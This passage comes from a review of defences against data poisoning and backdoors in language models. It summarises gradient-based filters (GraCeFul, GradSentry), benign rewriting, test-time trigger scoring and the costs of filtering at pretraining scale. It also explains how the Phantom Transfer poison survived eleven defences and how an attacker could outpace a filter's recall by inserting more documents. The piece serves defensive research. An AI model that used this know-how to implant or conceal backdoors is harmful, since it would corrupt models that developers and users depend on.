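2. Apply a discrete cosine transform to this gradient, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of slow and fast waves. Keep only the slowest eighth in each direction, or one 64th of the values.
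3. Compress what remains to 32 numbers per example, using the directions in which the dataset varies most.
4. Split all the examples into two clusters by cosine similarity, and discard the smaller cluster.

The transform in step 2 relies on earlier research that found that language models learn the simple link between a trigger and its response faster than the clean task, and that this difference appears in the low-frequency components. The choice of layer also affects how well the filter works. When Wu and colleagues took the gradients from the model's first layer instead, the attack success rate after filtering was between 60% and 99%.

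With the output layer, GraCeFul reduced the ASR to 0% for three attacks on each of four datasets, and accuracy stayed within about three percentage points of the undefended model's. It found at least 98.4% of the poisoned examples on three datasets. On WebQA, the smallest, it missed 37 to 43 of 340, apparently too few to implant the backdoor. The reported ASR is a lower limit because Wu and colleagues counted only responses that exactly matched the expected text, which would exclude a slightly different malicious sentence.

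Filtering one dataset took 40 minutes, compared with 114 minutes for CUBE and 252 minutes for the fine-tuning. The method also needs a lot of memory. The output layer of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights, so 1/64 of its gradient is two million numbers per example, or ten billion for a dataset of 5,000 examples.

### GradSentry: a score for each example

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, use the same gradients without clustering them. They measure how widely each gradient spreads over different directions. A singular value decomposition splits the gradient matrix into separate directions, and each singular value σ gives the strength of one of them. The score is the normalised spectral entropy

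H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log k, with pⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ

where both sums run over the k largest singular values. H is close to 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all k are equally strong. With k = 4, singular values of 17, 1, 1 and 1 give a score of 0.42, while 3, 3, 2 and 2 give 0.99.

GradSentry works as follows:

1. Compute the output-layer gradient of one example, and keep the first eighth of its rows and columns.
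2. Find the 16 largest singular values and compute H.
3. After scoring every example, draw a smoothed curve of how often each score occurs. If the curve has two peaks, place the threshold at the lowest point between them. Otherwise, use 0.7.
4. Discard every example whose score exceeds the threshold.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to what the model learns from each example. A clean example mainly reinforces what the model has already learned, so its gradient is concentrated in a few directions. The gradient of a poisoned example is more spread out because the model has to learn both the answer and the link between the trigger and the malicious sentence.

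The GradSentry experiments used Llama-2-7B and the same four datasets, which each contain 3,401 to 5,000 examples. Three attacks inserted words or a sentence as the trigger, and a fourth rewrote the question in the style of the Bible. With 10% of the data poisoned, GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset, and the attack success rate was 0%. In further tests at poison rates from 1% (34 to 50 examples in these datasets) to 90%, it again found all the poison. GraCeFul cannot work when most of the data is poisoned, because it then discards the clean cluster.

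The two filters differ most on data without any poison, where every removal is a mistake:

| Dataset | Poison found by GraCeFul, at 10% poison | Poison found by GradSentry, at 10% poison | Clean data removed by GraCeFul, no poison | Clean data removed by GradSentry, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 88.5–89.7% | 100% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 100% | 4.3% | 0.06% |
| CoQA | 99.0–100% | 100% | 22.4% | 0.06% |
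| NQ | 98.4–99.6% | 100% | 8.3% | 0.58% |

All the figures in the table come from Zhao and colleagues. GraCeFul always makes two clusters and discards one, so it always removes some examples. GradSentry was also faster. It took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example and filtered each dataset in under four minutes, while GraCeFul took three to ten minutes on the same hardware. Two researchers worked on both methods, and there is no independent comparison here.

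### Poison or length

The high scores may have a simpler cause than the one Zhao and colleagues propose. They write the output-layer gradient as

∇L = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

The sum has one term for each token that the model learns to predict, which in fine-tuning usually means each token of the answer. The vector pₜ holds the predicted probabilities, eₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 everywhere else, and hₜ is the model's internal representation at position t. With more tokens, the terms can point in more directions.

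If all the terms were perpendicular and equal in length, a three-token answer would score 0.40 and a twelve-token answer 0.90. The score would pass 0.7 at about seven tokens, whether or not the example was poisoned. Real terms don't meet these conditions, so this is only a rough guide. But answers in these datasets are usually a few words long, and every attack in the tests lengthened them by appending the same malicious sentence. The results therefore don't distinguish the effect of poisoning from the effect of length. An attack that replaces a short answer with an equally short wrong one would be a harder test.

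Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry against an attacker who knows the method and dilutes the poisoned examples with ordinary text. GradSentry still found all of the poisoned examples. The researchers attribute this partly to the malicious sentence, which remained in every example and had a strong effect on the gradient. They did not test an attacker who searches directly for poisoned text with low entropy, and they limit their claim of robustness accordingly.

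### Running a filter on a mini-batch

GraCeFul needs the whole dataset at once, because both the compression to 32 numbers and the clustering compare examples with one another. It would discard the smaller of two clusters if applied to a single mini-batch, even when the batch contained no poison.

GradSentry can score each example without reference to the others, so a developer could in principle compute the scores during training and leave high-scoring examples out of the update. Only the threshold depends on the rest of the data. A developer could set it using a sample scored in advance, but it would have to suit the model. Zhao and colleagues found that the best threshold was about 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral, and often around 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia. On Llama-2-7B, the best threshold also varied between datasets, from about 0.75 to 0.82.

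The scores would probably also drift during training, because the terms for the malicious sentence shrink once the model has learned to predict it, as poisoned gradients did with images. Zhao and colleagues filtered their data before training and did not test the method on mini-batches during training.

### Rewriting the data with another model

A developer can also try to make poisoned text harmless without finding it. In *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), Halloran and Bhatt use a second language model to rewrite every fine-tuning example. If the new wording omits the trigger or replaces the harmful answer, the fine-tuned model can't learn the backdoor from that example.

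Their method, open-book benign rewriting, gives the rewriter harmless examples to imitate:

1. For each training example, retrieve the most similar texts from a collection that the developer trusts.
2. Give the rewriter these texts, the training example and an instruction to produce a safe version.
3. Fine-tune the model on the rewritten examples only.

Halloran and Bhatt prove, under their assumptions, that adding harmless texts makes a harmless result more likely. Their theorem does not give the resulting probability, which can only be measured by experiment.

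The tests covered five backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Rewriting with the retrieved texts reduced the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%, with results ranging from 16.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 44.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Rewriting without the retrieved texts left the average at 40.2%, and CleanGen left it at 49.0%. Most of the alternatives weakened the backdoors much less than rewriting with the retrieved texts did.

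Some of the remaining attack success rate may come from examples in which the rewriter kept both the trigger and the harmful content. A trigger made of ordinary words looks like part of the request, so the rewriter is not especially likely to remove it.

The method also helped against poison without a trigger. When 2% of 5,000 examples taught general compliance with harmful requests, the poisoned models complied with 57% to 76% of such requests. Rewriting lowered this to 26% to 35%. Much of the damage remained, since the two Llama models had complied with less than 3% before the attack. Simple paraphrasing did not help these two models.

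Rewriting also changes the clean examples. To measure the effect, Halloran and Bhatt rewrote a clean instruction dataset and fine-tuned all four models on it. Average scores on seven standard benchmarks stayed level or rose by up to about 1.5 points. Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, so they could easily miss altered quotations, lost dialect or small errors in rare facts. The defence also depends on a trustworthy rewriter, since a poisoned one could add its own content to every example.

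In a timing test with one attack, rewriting increased the total time for data preparation, fine-tuning and testing by 38.5%, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. CleanGen took 33.7 minutes, nearly all of it while the finished model was answering.

### Poison that survives paraphrasing

Rewriting works best when the harmful content lies in particular words. Draganov, Dur and colleagues spread it over an entire dataset in *Phantom Transfer* (2026). They told a teacher model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write concise answers to 52,000 general prompts. They then removed every answer that mentioned the subject or that another model rated as favourable to it. The remaining answers looked ordinary, such as one that defined an API as "A software intermediary."

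Models fine-tuned on these answers still often named the chosen subject as their favourite. Unlike in earlier attacks of this type, this also happened when the teacher and the trained model came from different families. In a version with a password, the trained models showed the preference only when the password was present.

The attack survived eleven defences, including spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE, all applied to numerical representations of the text, and a language model given an exact description of the attack. Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on labelled examples of the poison to identify text as clean or as one of four kinds of poison. It was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Paraphrasing every answer with another model removed some traces of the subject, in one case changing the British "bin liners" to "trash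 bags", but did not reliably stop the attack.

In the main experiments, however, the attacker wrote the whole dataset, so a filter that discarded half of it would leave a smaller dataset that was still entirely poisoned. Success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not the number. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. The attack is therefore a greater threat to a developer who gets most of a fine-tuning set from one supplier than to one who collects a few bad documents from the web. Draganov and colleagues recommend checking where data came from and auditing the finished model, although their audits detected the attack only some of the time.

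### Scoring words at test time

Gradients can also help find triggers in the input of a trained model. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, score each word by how much attention it receives in the model and how strongly it affects the prediction. If the highest-scoring word in a text exceeds a limit set on clean data, the defence changes one or two of its characters. On BERT and two smaller text classifiers, this lowered the ASR to 9% or less in all but one test, where it was 20.1%. The triggers were mostly rare words, which are easy to single out. The method does not clean training data, and Das and colleagues did not test it on text generation.

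### 250 poisoned documents among 260 million

Souly and colleagues poisoned models with 250 documents, and the largest of these models trained on 260 billion tokens. At about 1,000 tokens per document, that would be 260 million documents. A hypothetical filter finds 99% of the poison (its recall) and wrongly removes 0.1% of the clean documents.

The filter would catch about 248 of the 250 poisoned documents but also remove about 260,000 clean ones, so only about one in a thousand removed documents would be poisoned. Reviewing them all at one minute each would take one person more than two working years. The developer could instead discard them all without review. This would remove 0.1% of the data, which would hardly affect the model unless the losses fell mainly on one kind of text, such as a rare language.

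Precision, the share of removals that are correct, therefore matters little at this scale, but the false-positive rate still matters because a small change in it affects millions of documents. The filter would remove 1.5 million documents at GradSentry's false-positive rate on clean NQ data, and almost 28 million at its rate on WebQA.

Recall decides whether the attack works. Since 100 documents were too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a filter with a recall of 60% might already suffice against an attacker who inserts exactly 250. The attacker can respond by inserting more:

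| Poison that the filter finds | Documents inserted so that 250 remain | Share of all documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 2,500 | 0.001% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 0.1% |

Each step multiplies the attacker's work by ten. Graf and colleagues' estimate for comment sections implies that placing 2,500 documents would take about 1.9 million attempts and placing 25,000 would take 19 million. At a recall of 99.9%, the attacker would again need to poison about 0.1% of the data, the rate Zhang and colleagues assumed in 2024.

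The table assumes that every poisoned document is equally easy to detect and that the filter's threshold stays the same as the attacker adds more. Either assumption could be wrong. Thousands of similar documents might form a cluster that 250 would not, which would help the defender. But a filter with 90% recall might catch nine kinds of poison every time and always miss the tenth, and an attacker who discovered the tenth kind would need only 250 documents.

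### From fine-tuning sets to pretraining

The published filters would have trouble with such sparse poison. GraCeFul would have to compare gradients from 260 million documents, and even its reduced gradients would fill about a petabyte at two bytes per number. The two largest groups in web text are also unlikely to be clean and poisoned documents. If they were prose and program code, for example, the filter would discard all the code.

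GradSentry avoids the comparisons, but its automatic threshold relies on poisoned scores forming a visible peak. Even at its lowest false-positive rate, about 156,000 clean documents would score above the threshold, and 250 poisoned ones would not form a noticeable peak among them. Length may also be a bigger problem, because a document of 1,000 tokens contributes 1,000 terms to the gradient, so one added sentence may hardly change its score.

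Scoring 260 million examples at 20 to 50 milliseconds each would take one processor between 60 and 150 days. Those times per example come from short questions and answers on a model with 7 billion parameters, so full documents would take longer. As a rule of thumb, running a model over a text takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so scoring the whole dataset with a model as large as the final one would add roughly a third to the computation for training. A smaller scoring model would need less computation, but the poison might not affect it in the same way. Rewriting the dataset would require another model to generate some 260 billion tokens.

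None of the filtering or rewriting experiments described here used a pretraining dataset with a few hundred poisoned documents. The GraCeFul and GradSentry experiments used at most 5,000 examples, with poison rates of 1% or more. Zhao and colleagues say that use in pretraining needs further investigation, and Souly and colleagues call for defences that work at scale against a constant number of poisoned documents.

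The gibberish documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment may be relatively easy to filter, because each contained several hundred random tokens, but subtler poison is harder to detect. Souly and colleagues cite work by Wassim Bouaziz and others in which a model learned a response to a secret prompt that never appeared in its training text, so searching the text for that prompt would find nothing. They also point out that the defender has an advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can then inspect the stored data and the trained model with methods the attacker may not have anticipated.
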